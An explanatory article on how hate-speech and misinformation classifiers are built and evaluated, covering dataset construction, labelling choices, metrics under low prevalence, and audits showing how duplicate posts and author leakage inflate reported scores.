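# How reliable hate-speech and misinformation classifiers are for content moderation, and how dataset construction distorts their measured accuracy

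## How classifiers are built, labelled and scored

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform keeps, removes or shows to fewer people. Human moderators cannot read everything. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a record of one day on Twitter (now X), 21 September 2022, with about 375 million posts by 40 million users. Platforms therefore rely on classifiers, which are models that give a post a label, such as hateful or not hateful, or a score for that label. A classifier learns from posts that people have labelled, and researchers test it by comparing its output with people's labels on other posts.

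Most public evidence about the reliability of classifiers comes from comparing their output with human labels, so it can be no better than the labelled posts used. Dataset creators choose which posts to collect, write the labelling instructions, pick the annotators and settle their disagreements. These choices sometimes change a classifier's score more than using a better model does.

### What the labels mean

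Hate speech attacks people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion, race or gender. Offensive language is abusive or profane but does not attack anyone for such a characteristic. For example, crudely calling a stranger a fool is offensive, while crudely calling everyone of the stranger's religion a fool is hate speech. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built a dataset that labels the two separately. They pointed out that people also use slurs when quoting rap lyrics or talking among themselves, and that a classifier trained on data that combines the two categories will label many of these people as hate speakers.

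Datasets define hate speech differently. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, counted a text as hateful if it met any one of eleven criteria. Two of these, criticising a minority without a well-founded argument and defending xenophobia or sexism, require no insult. Tonneau and colleagues count politics among the grounds for hate, so a tweet calling Greens vermin is hateful in their data. Under a definition limited to grounds such as race, religion and gender, it would be merely offensive. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text and found that 71 borrowed an earlier definition, 41 wrote their own and 23 reported none. A classifier that applies one definition correctly can therefore score badly against labels based on another.

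Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the poster means to deceive. Much of the research uses the term "fake news", whose definitions differ on intent. D'Ulizia's (2021) survey of 27 datasets, *Fake news detection*, contrasts a narrow definition (a news article that is intentionally and verifiably false) with broader ones that also include hoaxes, rumours and satire. Some datasets define a rumour as a claim that was unverified when people began to spread it and may turn out to be true, while others use the word for a false post.

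A reader can usually recognise hate speech from the words of the post. The exceptions are mostly replies. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, found tweets that might have been hateful but made no sense without the conversation around them. Whether a post is false, however, depends on facts outside it. Wang's *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements that editors at the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had graded on six levels from "pants on fire" to "true". One is a remark by Donald Trump that growth in US gross domestic product is never below zero. Nothing in its wording shows that it is false, but the official statistics that PolitiFact's editor checked showed negative growth 42 times in 68 years.

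Wang's own tests support this. The best classifier that used only the words of a statement assigned the correct grade, out of six, to 27.0% of the test statements, against 20.8% for always guessing the most common grade. Adding the speaker's name, party, job and record raised this to 27.4%, or about five more statements out of 1,283. On a second held-out set, the same addition lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 24.7%. Wang presented the extra information as a significant improvement, but the differences are too small to support that claim. The models date from 2017, and a current language model has learned far more facts, but it still needs outside evidence to judge a claim about something that happened after its training.

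Some systems supply the missing evidence by looking up web sources or structured databases of facts. Rumour classifiers tend to use the tree of replies and reposts under a claim, on the theory that false claims spread differently or attract more doubt. This evidence is indirect, since it reflects how people reacted and not whether they were right. It also does not exist when a claim is first posted, which is when stopping a false claim would do the most good.

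### The datasets that recur

Studies often reuse the same few datasets. For hate speech, these are the two already introduced, a larger one by Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (*Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, 2018), and HatEval, which Basile, Bosco and colleagues made for a competition on hate against immigrants and women (*SemEval-2019 Task 5*, 2019). For misinformation, the usual choices are LIAR, Twitter15, Twitter16, PHEME and a set from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. *Towards Propagation Uncertainty* (2021) lists the sizes of Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME, and *Enhancing Rumor Detection in Social Media Using Dynamic Propagation Structures* (2020) describes the Weibo set.

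| Dataset | Size | Way of finding posts | Share hateful or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | Searches for slurs, hashtags and topic words | 32% racist or sexist |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 tweets | Tweets containing a term from a hate lexicon | About 6% hateful |
| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 tweets | Random stream, plus 12.5% chosen for negative tone and offensive words | 7.5% of judgments hateful |
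| HatEval | 19,600 tweets (English and Spanish) | Accounts of likely victims, histories of known haters, keywords | About 42% hateful |
| Twitter15 and Twitter16 | 1,490 and 818 claims | Claims that rumour-checking sites had covered, plus non-rumours | 25% false |
| PHEME | 2,402 rumours | Twitter conversations about breaking news | 27% false |
| Weibo | 4,664 events (3.8 million posts) | Posts that Sina's moderation centre listed as false, plus unreported posts | 50% false |
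| LIAR | 12,836 statements | Statements that PolitiFact chose to check | Six grades, the commonest about 21% |

The shares in the last column don't reflect how common hateful or false posts are on the platforms. One dataset labels 42% of its tweets hateful, and another labels half of its Weibo posts false. In random samples of tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech made up 0.7% on average.

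### From a stream of posts to a test set

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) divides dataset construction into seven decisions, from defining hate to merging the labels. Splitting the data and publishing it come afterwards, and both can also distort a classifier's score.

Dataset makers first choose a source of posts. Of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 70 use data from Twitter, 15 from Facebook, 11 from YouTube and 10 from Reddit. This ranking probably depends more on how easily researchers could download posts than on where hate is worst. A classifier trained on short public tweets may do worse on long comments in a private group, and researchers cannot detect this by testing it on tweets.

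The next step, selecting posts to label, does the most to make a dataset differ from the platform it came from. Hateful posts are rare. Founta and colleagues estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label, so a random sample consists mostly of harmless posts. Dataset builders therefore usually search for likely candidates. In the survey, 73 datasets used keywords or hashtags, 26 gathered posts from pages or accounts that attract hate, and 25 followed particular users. The survey cites only four examples of random sampling.

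Each remedy distorts the data. Davidson and colleagues started from a crowd-built lexicon of hateful terms, so their data contains no hate speech phrased without a listed word. The lexicon was also loose enough to include "charlie" and "bird". Waseem and Hovy searched for seventeen terms, including the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They note that much of the sexism in their data comes from viewers of that show. All 1,972 of their racist tweets come from nine users. A classifier can do well on such data by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not outside it, such as the name of a television show or the habits of nine people.

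Only about 10% of the tweets that Basile and colleagues labelled for HatEval were hateful, so they over-represented these in the release until they made up about 42%. This is sensible for training, because a classifier needs examples of both classes, but they altered the test set in the same way. Scores on that test set therefore don't reflect performance on a real platform, where hateful tweets are much rarer. Founta and colleagues were more careful. They drew 70,000 of their tweets at random from Twitter's public stream, after removing spam, retweets and text in other languages, and added 10,000 that software had picked for strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. Only about 4% of the random tweets were abusive or hateful.

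For misinformation, how items are selected determines what counts as true as well as what counts as false. *CED* (2018) reports extending the Weibo data by the original method, taking rumours from Sina's community management centre and non-rumours from ordinary threads that nobody had reported there. The non-rumours were therefore unreported rather than verified, and the two classes may differ in topic and audience as much as in truth. LIAR avoids this problem because PolitiFact graded both true and false statements, but it includes only statements that PolitiFact's editors thought worth checking.

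Annotators then label the selected posts, following guidelines that Bhandari, following Röttger and colleagues, calls either prescriptive or descriptive. Prescriptive guidelines ask annotators to apply one set of rules regardless of their personal views, which suits a platform that enforces a written policy. Descriptive guidelines ask for each annotator's own opinion, so disagreement is part of the result. If a classifier is trained on opinions and then scored against labels based on rules, some of its apparent errors will arise only because annotators were asked a different question for each set of labels.

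The choice of labels also affects how often annotators agree. Founta and colleagues first offered annotators five kinds of inappropriate speech, and the annotators mostly could not agree on which kind applied to tweets that people had already agreed were inappropriate. The team then dropped "cyberbullying" and merged "offensive" and "aggressive" into "abusive". Agreement rose sharply, partly because the task had become easier. As a result, "abusive" in that dataset covers much of what Davidson and colleagues call "offensive", and researchers who combine the two datasets have to decide whether to treat the labels as one class.

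Of the 135 surveyed datasets, 78 include no information about their annotators. Founta and colleagues reported that 48% of the people who labelled their English tweets came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States. Their labels aren't necessarily wrong, but some of these annotators will have missed slang and allusions that an American reader would catch. Even people who share a background disagree about such posts, which leads to label noise, meaning labels that are wrong or would differ if someone labelled the post again.

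The rule for merging several annotators' opinions into one label can change how many posts count as hate speech. In the survey, 48 datasets use a simple majority, 27 call in extra annotators and 9 discard the posts on which people disagreed. Davidson and colleagues had at least three people label each tweet. About 5.8% of the tweets (roughly 1,430) were hate speech by majority vote, but only 1.3% (roughly 320) by unanimous vote. In Founta and colleagues' dataset, about 7.5% of tweets received their final label on two votes out of five. Discarding disputed posts avoids such weakly supported labels but removes the hard cases from the test, so the classifier is scored only on posts that people found easy, although it will face both kinds on a platform.

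Researchers next divide the labelled posts into a training set and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. If information about the test posts reaches the classifier during training, its score rises even though the classifier is no better. This is called data leakage, and dividing the posts at random does not prevent it. Near-duplicates, which differ only in small edits, user names or links, can end up in both sets, as can posts by the same author. Only nine people wrote all the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, so almost every author of a racist tweet in a random test set will also appear in the training set. Leakage can also come from a feature. LIAR includes counts of how many of each speaker's statements PolitiFact had put in each grade. Those counts include the statement being classified, so Wang told users to subtract it first. Davidson and colleagues describe training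 their final model on the entire dataset and then using it to predict the label of each tweet. If their published scores come from those predictions, the scores measure performance on posts the model had already seen, and performance on new posts would be lower.

The way datasets are published adds a last distortion. To respect users' deletions, many researchers release only tweet IDs, and other researchers must download the text again. Madukwe, Gao and Xue (2020), in *In Data We Trust*, tried this in June 2020 and recovered 18,943 of the 80,000 tweets of Founta and colleagues. Hateful posts are more likely to be lost because platforms remove them and suspend the accounts behind them. An earlier attempt that they cite recovered 69,000 tweets, and the hateful share had already dropped from 7.5% to 4%. *Rumour Detection via News Propagation Dynamics and User Representation Learning* (2019)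 reports that about 13.8% of one Twitter rumour dataset was missing. Two teams that report results on the same dataset may therefore have used quite different posts.

### How researchers score a classifier

With a test set in hand, researchers sort the classifier's answers into four counts. Taking "hateful" as the label of interest, true positives (TP) are hateful posts that the classifier flagged, false positives (FP) are harmless posts that it flagged, false negatives (FN) are hateful posts that it missed, and true negatives (TN) are harmless posts that it left alone. The common metrics follow from these:

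- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged posts that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier flagged. Improving one usually worsens the other, because a lower threshold for flagging catches more hate speech but also more harmless posts. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is low if either is low.

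Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand and the least useful here. If 0.5% of posts are hateful, a program that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate. Macro-F1 is meant to prevent this by giving the rare class as much weight as the common one. Researchers compute F1 separately for "hateful" and "not hateful", then average the two. On HatEval's English test set, labelling every post "not hateful" gives an accuracy of 58% but a macro-F1 of only 0.37. The winning entry had a macro-F1 of 0.651.

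An average weighted by class size hides more of a classifier's weakness on small classes. Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90, but for hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, for an F1 of 0.51. The overall figure is high because more than three quarters of their tweets are offensive but not hateful, and the classifier handled those well. The 0.90 therefore does not measure how well it finds hate speech.

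All of these metrics need a fixed threshold. Average precision does not. Researchers rank the test posts from the highest score to the lowest, go down the list, and record precision (P) and recall (R) at each position k:

- average precision = sum over k of (R at k − R at k−1) × P at k

Average precision adds up the precision at each position in a ranked list, weighted by the rise in recall there. Recall rises only at hateful posts, so without ties the sum equals the average of the precision values at those positions. If a list of five posts has hateful ones in first and third place, the precision values are 1/1 and 2/3, and average precision is 0.83. The result is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A scorer that ranks posts at random gets a value about equal to the prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful, which is roughly 0.42 on HatEval and 0.007 on an average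 random sample of tweets. An average precision of 0.40 would therefore be no better than chance on HatEval but far better than chance on the random sample, so scores from different datasets can't be meaningfully compared without knowing the prevalence in each.

### What prevalence does to precision

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.5% are hateful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. It therefore flags 4,500 of the 5,000 hateful posts and 49,750 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 4,500 out of 54,250, or about 8%.

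On a test set of 10,000 posts, half of them hateful, the same classifier again flags 4,500 of the 5,000 hateful posts, but only 250 of the 5,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 4,500 out of 4,750, or about 95%.

| | Platform, 0.5% hateful | Test set, 50% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 8% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

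The classifier has not changed. Precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f), where p is prevalence, r is recall and f is the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged. When p is small, wrong flags outnumber correct ones unless f is also very small. To reach even 50% precision on this platform at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.45% of harmless posts. That elevenfold reduction would barely raise its score on the balanced test set. Accuracy is higher on the platform than on the test set, even though most of the classifier's flags there are wrong.

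The calculation assumes that r and f are the same on the platform as in the test set, which is seldom true. Harmless tweets in a keyword-collected test set are often full of slurs and heated argument, which makes them harder to classify than the small talk that fills a real feed, so f may be lower on the platform. Recall may also be lower, because the platform contains hateful posts that no keyword search would have found. The formula corrects only for prevalence, so a random sample from the platform is much more useful than an adjusted test score.

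### What platforms do with a score

How much a given precision matters depends on what the platform does next. Under automatic removal, posts above a threshold come down without human review. At the example's 8% precision, the platform would remove eleven harmless posts for every hateful one, so removal needs a threshold high enough that nearly every flag is right, even if the classifier then misses most hate. Demotion leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. A mistake only shrinks the author's audience, so a platform can accept more mistakes in order to reach more of the hate. In triage, human moderators see the highest-scoring posts first. At 8% precision, they read about twelve posts to find one hateful one, which is slow but sixteen times better than reading at random. Triage depends on the order of the list, which average precision measures. Platforms also fill these queues from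 user reports and lists of banned words, and their own classifiers can use an account's history and the surrounding conversation, as Tonneau and colleagues point out. A public test of a text-only classifier therefore measures only one part of the system.

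## Audits of duplicate posts and leaks between training and test data

A test score shows how a classifier handles new posts only if the test posts are new to it. That is hard to ensure on social media, where people often repeat each other's posts. Users retweet, campaigners paste one slogan into many accounts, and bots send the same message with a different user name or link each time. News events also produce copies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, people posted near-identical messages about vaccination within a very short time (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*). Searching for keywords to build a dataset raises the share of copies, because everyone who repeats a slogan also repeats its words. Mu and colleagues found that the datasets with the most copies usually came from keyword searches.

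Suppose researchers send a random 80% of a dataset to the training set and keep 20% for testing. A test post with one copy elsewhere in the dataset has an 80% chance that this copy is in the training set. With two copies elsewhere, the chance that at least one is there rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The classifier can then answer from memory, by repeating the label it learned for the copy. The accuracy it gains this way is:

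- gain = d × (a − b)

If 10% of test posts have a copy in the training set and a classifier gets 99% of those posts right, the effect on its measured accuracy depends on how well it would have done without the copies. A classifier that would have got 85% of those posts right gains 1.4 points, and one that would have got 50% right gains 4.9. Copies therefore inflate measured accuracy most when the classifier is weak without them.

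### Twenty datasets before and after cleaning

Mu and colleagues checked 20 datasets for duplicates: five on offensive language, five on misinformation, five on stance (which side of an issue a post takes) and five on tasks such as detecting sarcasm or complaints. They first looked for identical texts and found some in 18 datasets. Then they replaced user names and links with placeholders, which revealed more copies in 17 datasets. Finally, they looked for near-duplicates by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, with a threshold of 20. For example, two tweets in a Twitter rumour dataset mourn the driver who died alongside the actor Paul Walker, and about nine edits separate them. Both are labelled "true rumour", so if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a classifier can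 label the second correctly from its similarity to the first.

A threshold of 20 edits is loose for tweets because any two posts of 20 characters or fewer fall within it, whatever they say. It also misses copied claims that someone has reworded. The near-duplicate counts are therefore less precise than the counts of exact copies.

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Mu and colleagues took BERTweet, a language model pre-trained on tweets, and trained it further on each dataset's labels. For the two Chinese datasets, they used a Chinese model of the same type. They split each dataset 80/20 into training and test sets, then trained on three versions of the training set: the full set, one without exact copies of test posts, and one without exact copies or near-duplicates of test posts. The test set stayed the same. Each figure below is an average of three runs.

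| Dataset | Exact copies | Exact and near copies | Macro-F1, full training set | Exact copies removed | Near copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 2.0% | 21.0% | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| Founta and colleagues | 12.7% | 18.5% | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| HatEval | 1.7% | 9.0% | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Twitter15 | 4.2% | 9.8% | 60.4 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Twitter16 | 7.0% | 9.5% | 62.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 |
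| PHEME | 1.9% | 9.8% | 84.7 | 84.1 | 83.8 |
| Weibo | 3.5% | 28.8% | 91.4 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

The effect of duplicate posts on measured accuracy varies widely between datasets. When copies of the test claims were removed from the training data, the classifier's score fell by almost 20 points on Twitter16 and by 1.2 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, but rose on HatEval. Mu and colleagues could run the test on 19 of the 20 datasets and report that copies had inflated the score on 14. Their printed macro-F1 figures show a fall on 13 datasets after the removal of exact copies, and eight of those falls are smaller than one point.

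The number of copies doesn't explain the differences. Founta and colleagues' dataset has the most exact copies in the table, and its score hardly moved. The difficulty of the task explains more. Twitter16 asks the classifier to sort claims into true, false, unverified and not a rumour, and the wording of a claim says little about that, so a remembered copy is worth a lot. Hate is usually visible in the words, and a classifier would have got most of the copied tweets right anyway. (PHEME scores high because the task there was only to tell rumours from other posts.)

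Duplicates may also barely raise a classifier's score if the dataset is easy without them. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited ISOT, a popular set of about 45,000 news articles labelled real or fake. After a random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9865. The real articles come from a single news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier can tell them apart by house style, whether or not it has seen them before. A small drop after removing duplicates therefore doesn't prove that the original score measured the ability to detect misinformation.

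Mu and colleagues also found that the classifiers correctly labelled about 99% of the exact copies and more than 90% of the near-duplicates among the test posts in the five misinformation datasets. The accompanying chart plots a slightly different measure, the share of copies among the wrong predictions, so the 99% is best read as "nearly all".

### How much of the drop comes from the copies

The headline result comes from Twitter16, which has only 818 claims. About 164 of them are in the test set, so each test claim changes accuracy by 0.6 points. Removing exact copies eliminates 57 claims. If all the copies come in pairs, 114 claims have a copy, and a random split should leave about 18 test claims, or 11% of the test set, with a copy in the training data. If the classifier got 99% of those right with the copies and did no better than its new average without them, the gain formula predicts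 a drop of about 5 points in accuracy. The actual drop was 7.7 points, and the difference is within the noise of three runs. For near-duplicates, the same reasoning predicts a drop of about 7 points, but accuracy fell by 13.2. So leakage is real in Twitter16, but the copies probably don't account for the whole drop.

Part of the remainder could come from the smaller training set, since removing posts leaves the classifier less to learn from. Mu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a set that had lost the same number of unrelated posts. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to isolating this effect, using classifiers that sort malicious programs into families from pictures of their code. Removing duplicates lowered the classifiers' scores by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial leakage,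 and had no measurable effect on the two with little or none. The researchers then held the model and its training set fixed and separately scored the test images that had a near-duplicate in training. The model classified between 94.1% and 100% of these correctly on every dataset. They also cite a face-recognition experiment in which deleting 15% of the training images as near-duplicates did no harm. Together these results suggest that copies in the test set matter much more than the lost training data, at least for images.

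Mu and colleagues ranked five snapshots of one classifier, saved after each of the last five rounds of training. They report that removing copies changed the ranking on 17 of 19 datasets, and conclude that claims about which method is best may need rechecking, though they did not compare different methods. The best and worst snapshots differ by 0.84 points on HatEval and 0.62 on Waseem and Hovy's data, which is about as much as a score changes when researchers train the same model again. The ranking also changed on P-Stance, a set of 21,574 tweets about politicians with only three exact copies, so it can change when there are almost no exact copies to remove. To show that copies distort leaderboards, researchers would have to rerun several different published methods, with repeated runs for each.

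Some of the paper's figures also disagree with each other:

- For Founta and colleagues' dataset it lists 87,291 distinct tweets after masking names and links, and then 88,263 after the further removal of near-duplicates, which is impossible.
- The best Twitter16 snapshot in the ranking test scores 75.3, whereas the average in the main experiment is 62.6.
- Asterisks mark the small falls on PHEME and Weibo as statistically significant but not the fall on Waseem and Hovy's data. An ordinary t-test on the printed averages and spreads gives the opposite result.
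- The 19,600 tweets listed as English for HatEval are the total for English and Spanish together.

The drop on Twitter16 holds up because it also appears in the ranking test, where the best snapshot's score fell from 75.3 to 67.2. The rise on HatEval disappears in that test, where the best snapshot scored 80.3 with the copies and 80.2 without them.

Copies also bias comparisons between kinds of model. A language model that classifies from instructions alone, without labelled examples, cannot profit from copies in a training set it never used. On a dataset of opinions about Covid vaccines, BERTweet led GPT-4o by 3.1 points with the full training set and by 1.4 points without near-duplicates. (The language model may have met the test posts in its own pre-training data, which is a separate leak.)

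### Copies with conflicting labels

When a dataset contains the same text twice, different annotators may label the two copies and sometimes disagree. In one of the stance datasets, one copy of a tweet listing the lessons Donald Trump had taught Republicans is labeled "neutral" and the other "against".

Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, looked for similar tweets with conflicting labels in the datasets of Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and colleagues, and Founta and colleagues. They trained five classifiers on each dataset. For each tweet that at least three classifiers got wrong, they found the most similar tweet in the same dataset, based on shared words with rare words given more weight, and checked whether the labels matched. They checked 3,112 hateful tweets in Founta and colleagues' data this way. The nearest tweet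 was labelled "abusive" for 1,547 of them, "normal" for 1,133 and "hate" for only 370.

These counts overstate the number of labelling errors, because the most similar tweet can still mean something else and the check covers only tweets that were already difficult for the classifiers. Identical texts with conflicting labels are much better evidence, and Awal and colleagues found many in Founta and colleagues' data. More than 10% of the tweets there are retweets, and most of these have inconsistent labels. One retweeted demand that producers hire trans boys to play trans boys is labelled "hate" in one place and "normal" in another. Founta and colleagues had described filtering out retweets, but Awal and colleagues used a version of about 100,000 tweets. Madukwe and colleagues mention that a version of this size was released later for a data challenge, so the filter may not have been applied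 to the enlarged release.

Identical posts with conflicting labels limit the accuracy a classifier can reach if it reads only the text. It must give both copies the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong. If 6% of the test posts are in such pairs, its accuracy cannot exceed 97%. Conflicting labels also reduce the gain from leakage, because a classifier that has memorized "normal" from the training copy will get the test copy wrong if its label is "hate". This is probably one reason why exact copies did not raise scores on the dataset that has the most of them in the table.

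Prompts with labeled examples have a similar weakness. Mu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify the Trump tweet after showing it the same tweet twice as an example, once labeled "against" and once "neutral". Without examples, it answered "against". With the two examples, and up to five others between them, it always answered "against" when that label came last, but switched to "neutral" in four of the six prompts where "neutral" came last. The test used only one tweet, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

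Merging datasets introduces still more conflicting labels. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes training a language model on many hate-speech datasets at once. The researchers filtered out exact duplicates whose labels disagreed, but report that conflicts between sentences with similar meanings are much harder to catch, because a subtle difference between two posts can justify different labels.

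### When the classifier learns the author

The copy test found little wrong with Waseem and Hovy's dataset, but an earlier audit had already shown that it leaks badly in other ways. In 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete's *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* rebuilt two systems with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on this dataset. The published code gave nearly the same results, with macro-F1 scores of 93.1 and 94.5. It also showed how test data had got into training, which neither paper had made clear.

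In the first system, by Badjatiya and colleagues, a neural network learned a list of numbers to represent each word, and a second model classified tweets from those numbers. The researchers tested the second model on tweets it had not seen, but they had trained the neural network on the whole dataset, including the labels, so the word representations already contained information about the test labels. When Arango and colleagues trained both models on the training tweets alone, macro-F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1, and F1 for sexist tweets fell from 89.3 to 60.9.

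Agrawal and Awekar included every hateful tweet three times to give their classifier more hateful examples. This is a standard technique called oversampling, but they did it before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues oversampled after the split instead, macro-F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

They also estimated how much a classifier could gain from the repeats alone. With 85% of the data in training, a tripled tweet has a 38% chance of appearing on both sides of the split. They took this 38% as the recall of a program that labels a test tweet hateful whenever its text also occurs in the training set. The program's recall would be much higher, because recall is measured only on hateful tweets already in the test set. Each of these has two other copies, and the chance that at least one is in training is 1 − 0.15²,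 so the program would find about 98% of them.

Even with both mistakes fixed, the scores were misleading because a few people had written most of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues could still download 14,949 of the tweets, which came from 1,590 users. Two accounts had written 65% of the hateful ones. One wrote at least 40% of the sexist tweets, and the other wrote more than 90% of the racist ones. They calculated that a program that only identified tweets from these two accounts would score 87%.

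With the data split by author, so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets, macro-F1 was 43.9 for the first system and 34.9 for the second, which found only 3.5% of the hateful tweets. Judging by the published recall figures, about half of the test tweets were hateful, and on such a set a program that never flags anything gets a macro-F1 of about 33. The second system was therefore close to useless on users who weren't in its training data.

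When Arango and colleagues split the data by author, they kept at least 85% of each class in the training set. This forced the most prolific accounts into training and left the hateful tweets of less active users for the test. Those users may also have written about other subjects, so the collapse in performance reflects new authors and, to an unknown extent, new topics. A platform would face both at once, so the low figure is still the more relevant one.

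Arango and colleagues found a similar result on other data when they trained both systems on all of Waseem and Hovy's dataset and tested them on 9,000 tweets from HatEval, where macro-F1 was 47.5 and 47.2. They then tried to repair the training data by allowing each user at most 250 tweets per class and adding the hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. The new mixture had 7,006 tweets, 2,920 of them hateful. When no author's tweets appeared in both the training and test data, the two systems scored 78.4 and 75.8 on this mixture.

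Scores on the mixture may overstate the recovery, because nearly half of its hateful tweets come from a source that contributed no harmless ones. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising which dataset a tweet came from. On HatEval, where this doesn't help, macro-F1 rose only to 51.6 and 54.1. F1 on the hateful class improved more, from about 21 to 52.8 and 62.3, mostly because the systems flagged far more tweets. Flagging every tweet in that test set would give a hateful-class F1 of 59.

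Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, trained a hate-speech classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset and tested whether its internal representation of a tweet could be used to identify who wrote it. By then only 9,523 of the tweets were still available, and ten people had written 6,792 of them. A simple model identified which of the ten had written a tweet in 88% of cases, against 53% for always naming the most frequent author. The language model they began with already allowed 84% before any training on hate speech, and on two sets of Reddit comments that training made authors slightly harder to identify. More important for accuracy, the rate of false alarms differed widely between the ten authors, with a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 21 points, so some people's harmless tweets were much more likely to be flagged than others'.

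It can be reasonable to give a classifier information about a tweet's author. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020), which uses the three datasets from the audit by Arango and colleagues, treats a user's past tweets as evidence about the next one. Platforms have this history, and it is reasonable to watch someone who has posted forty racist messages. A score obtained this way is legitimate as long as researchers disclose the method and report separately how the classifier does on users without a history. The problem with the earlier results was that nobody knew the classifiers were relying on who wrote the tweets. Outsiders often can't check for this. When Arango and colleagues asked the HatEval organisers which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users.

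### Whether copies belong in a test

Real platforms contain many duplicate posts, so a test without them may understate how useful a classifier is. In practice, a classifier needs to recognise slogans that users post again after moderators remove them. If the aim is to estimate how much hate users see, a viral post should also count more than one that nobody shared.

A random split poorly imitates how a platform encounters duplicate posts. It ignores time, so the training copy may be newer than the test post, while a platform can only learn from copies that somebody has already labelled. Keyword searches also determine the proportion of copies in most datasets, which may differ from the proportion in a feed. A platform can catch repeats without a classifier by matching new posts against ones it has already judged, so it needs the classifier for posts that match nothing.

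One task in a 2025 competition on fact-checking tools was to rewrite a messy post as a single plain claim that a fact-checker could look up. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) reports that many test posts had near or exact copies in the training data, because different people had shared the same post. For a sizeable part of the test, it was good enough to return the stored answer for the most similar training post. Such a system would be sensible for a fact-checking newsroom, but its score is a poor measure of how well a program rewrites new claims.

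It is therefore best to report both numbers. Researchers can do this without retraining the classifier by leaving the test set unchanged and scoring the posts that have a copy in the training data separately from the rest, as the malware study did.

### Cleaning and splitting

Mu and colleagues recommend removing duplicate posts before labeling. They suggest masking user names and links, deleting the duplicates, and restoring the names if annotators need them. This avoids paying several people to label the same text and prevents conflicting labels. It worked for TBO, a 2023 dataset of offensive tweets that was cleaned before labeling. Mu and colleagues found only two exact copies among its 4,000 posts.

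For existing datasets, they suggest keeping one copy if the labels agree and dropping all copies if the labels conflict, unless someone can reliably relabel the text. Dropping them takes little work but, like discarding any disputed posts, makes the test easier than moderating the platform, so relabelling is better. Even without new labels, the conflicting copies show how often annotators label identical text differently.

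The right method for finding copies depends on what counts as a copy. Exact matching after masking is fast and makes almost no false matches. Levenshtein distance catches small edits but requires comparing every pair of posts, or about five billion comparisons for 100,000 posts. Comparing weighted word counts, as Awal and colleagues did, ignores word order and so finds rearranged slogans. The DS@GT team used a neural network that places texts of similar meaning close together. This can also find paraphrases, but it may link two posts that make opposite claims about the same event. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built tools for the much larger text collections used to train language models and found that training text overlapped with more than 4% of the validation examples in standard datasets. Researchers should put each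 group of copies entirely on one side of the split.

Splitting by author requires user identifiers, which dataset publishers can replace with random numbers. Training on older posts and testing on newer ones resembles how platforms use classifiers, and it keeps many bursts of duplicate posts on one side of the split, but it does not remove every leak. When Verma split the cleaned ISOT articles by date, average precision fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964, because the publishers' writing habits had not changed between the two periods. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, the date itself helps predict the label.

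*Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) used a harsher split, grouping hate-speech posts by a model's internal representations and assigning whole groups to training or testing. One of its two variants consistently produced far lower scores than a random split, even for models other than the one used to make the groups. The test is deliberately close to a worst case, so it is more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting everyday performance.

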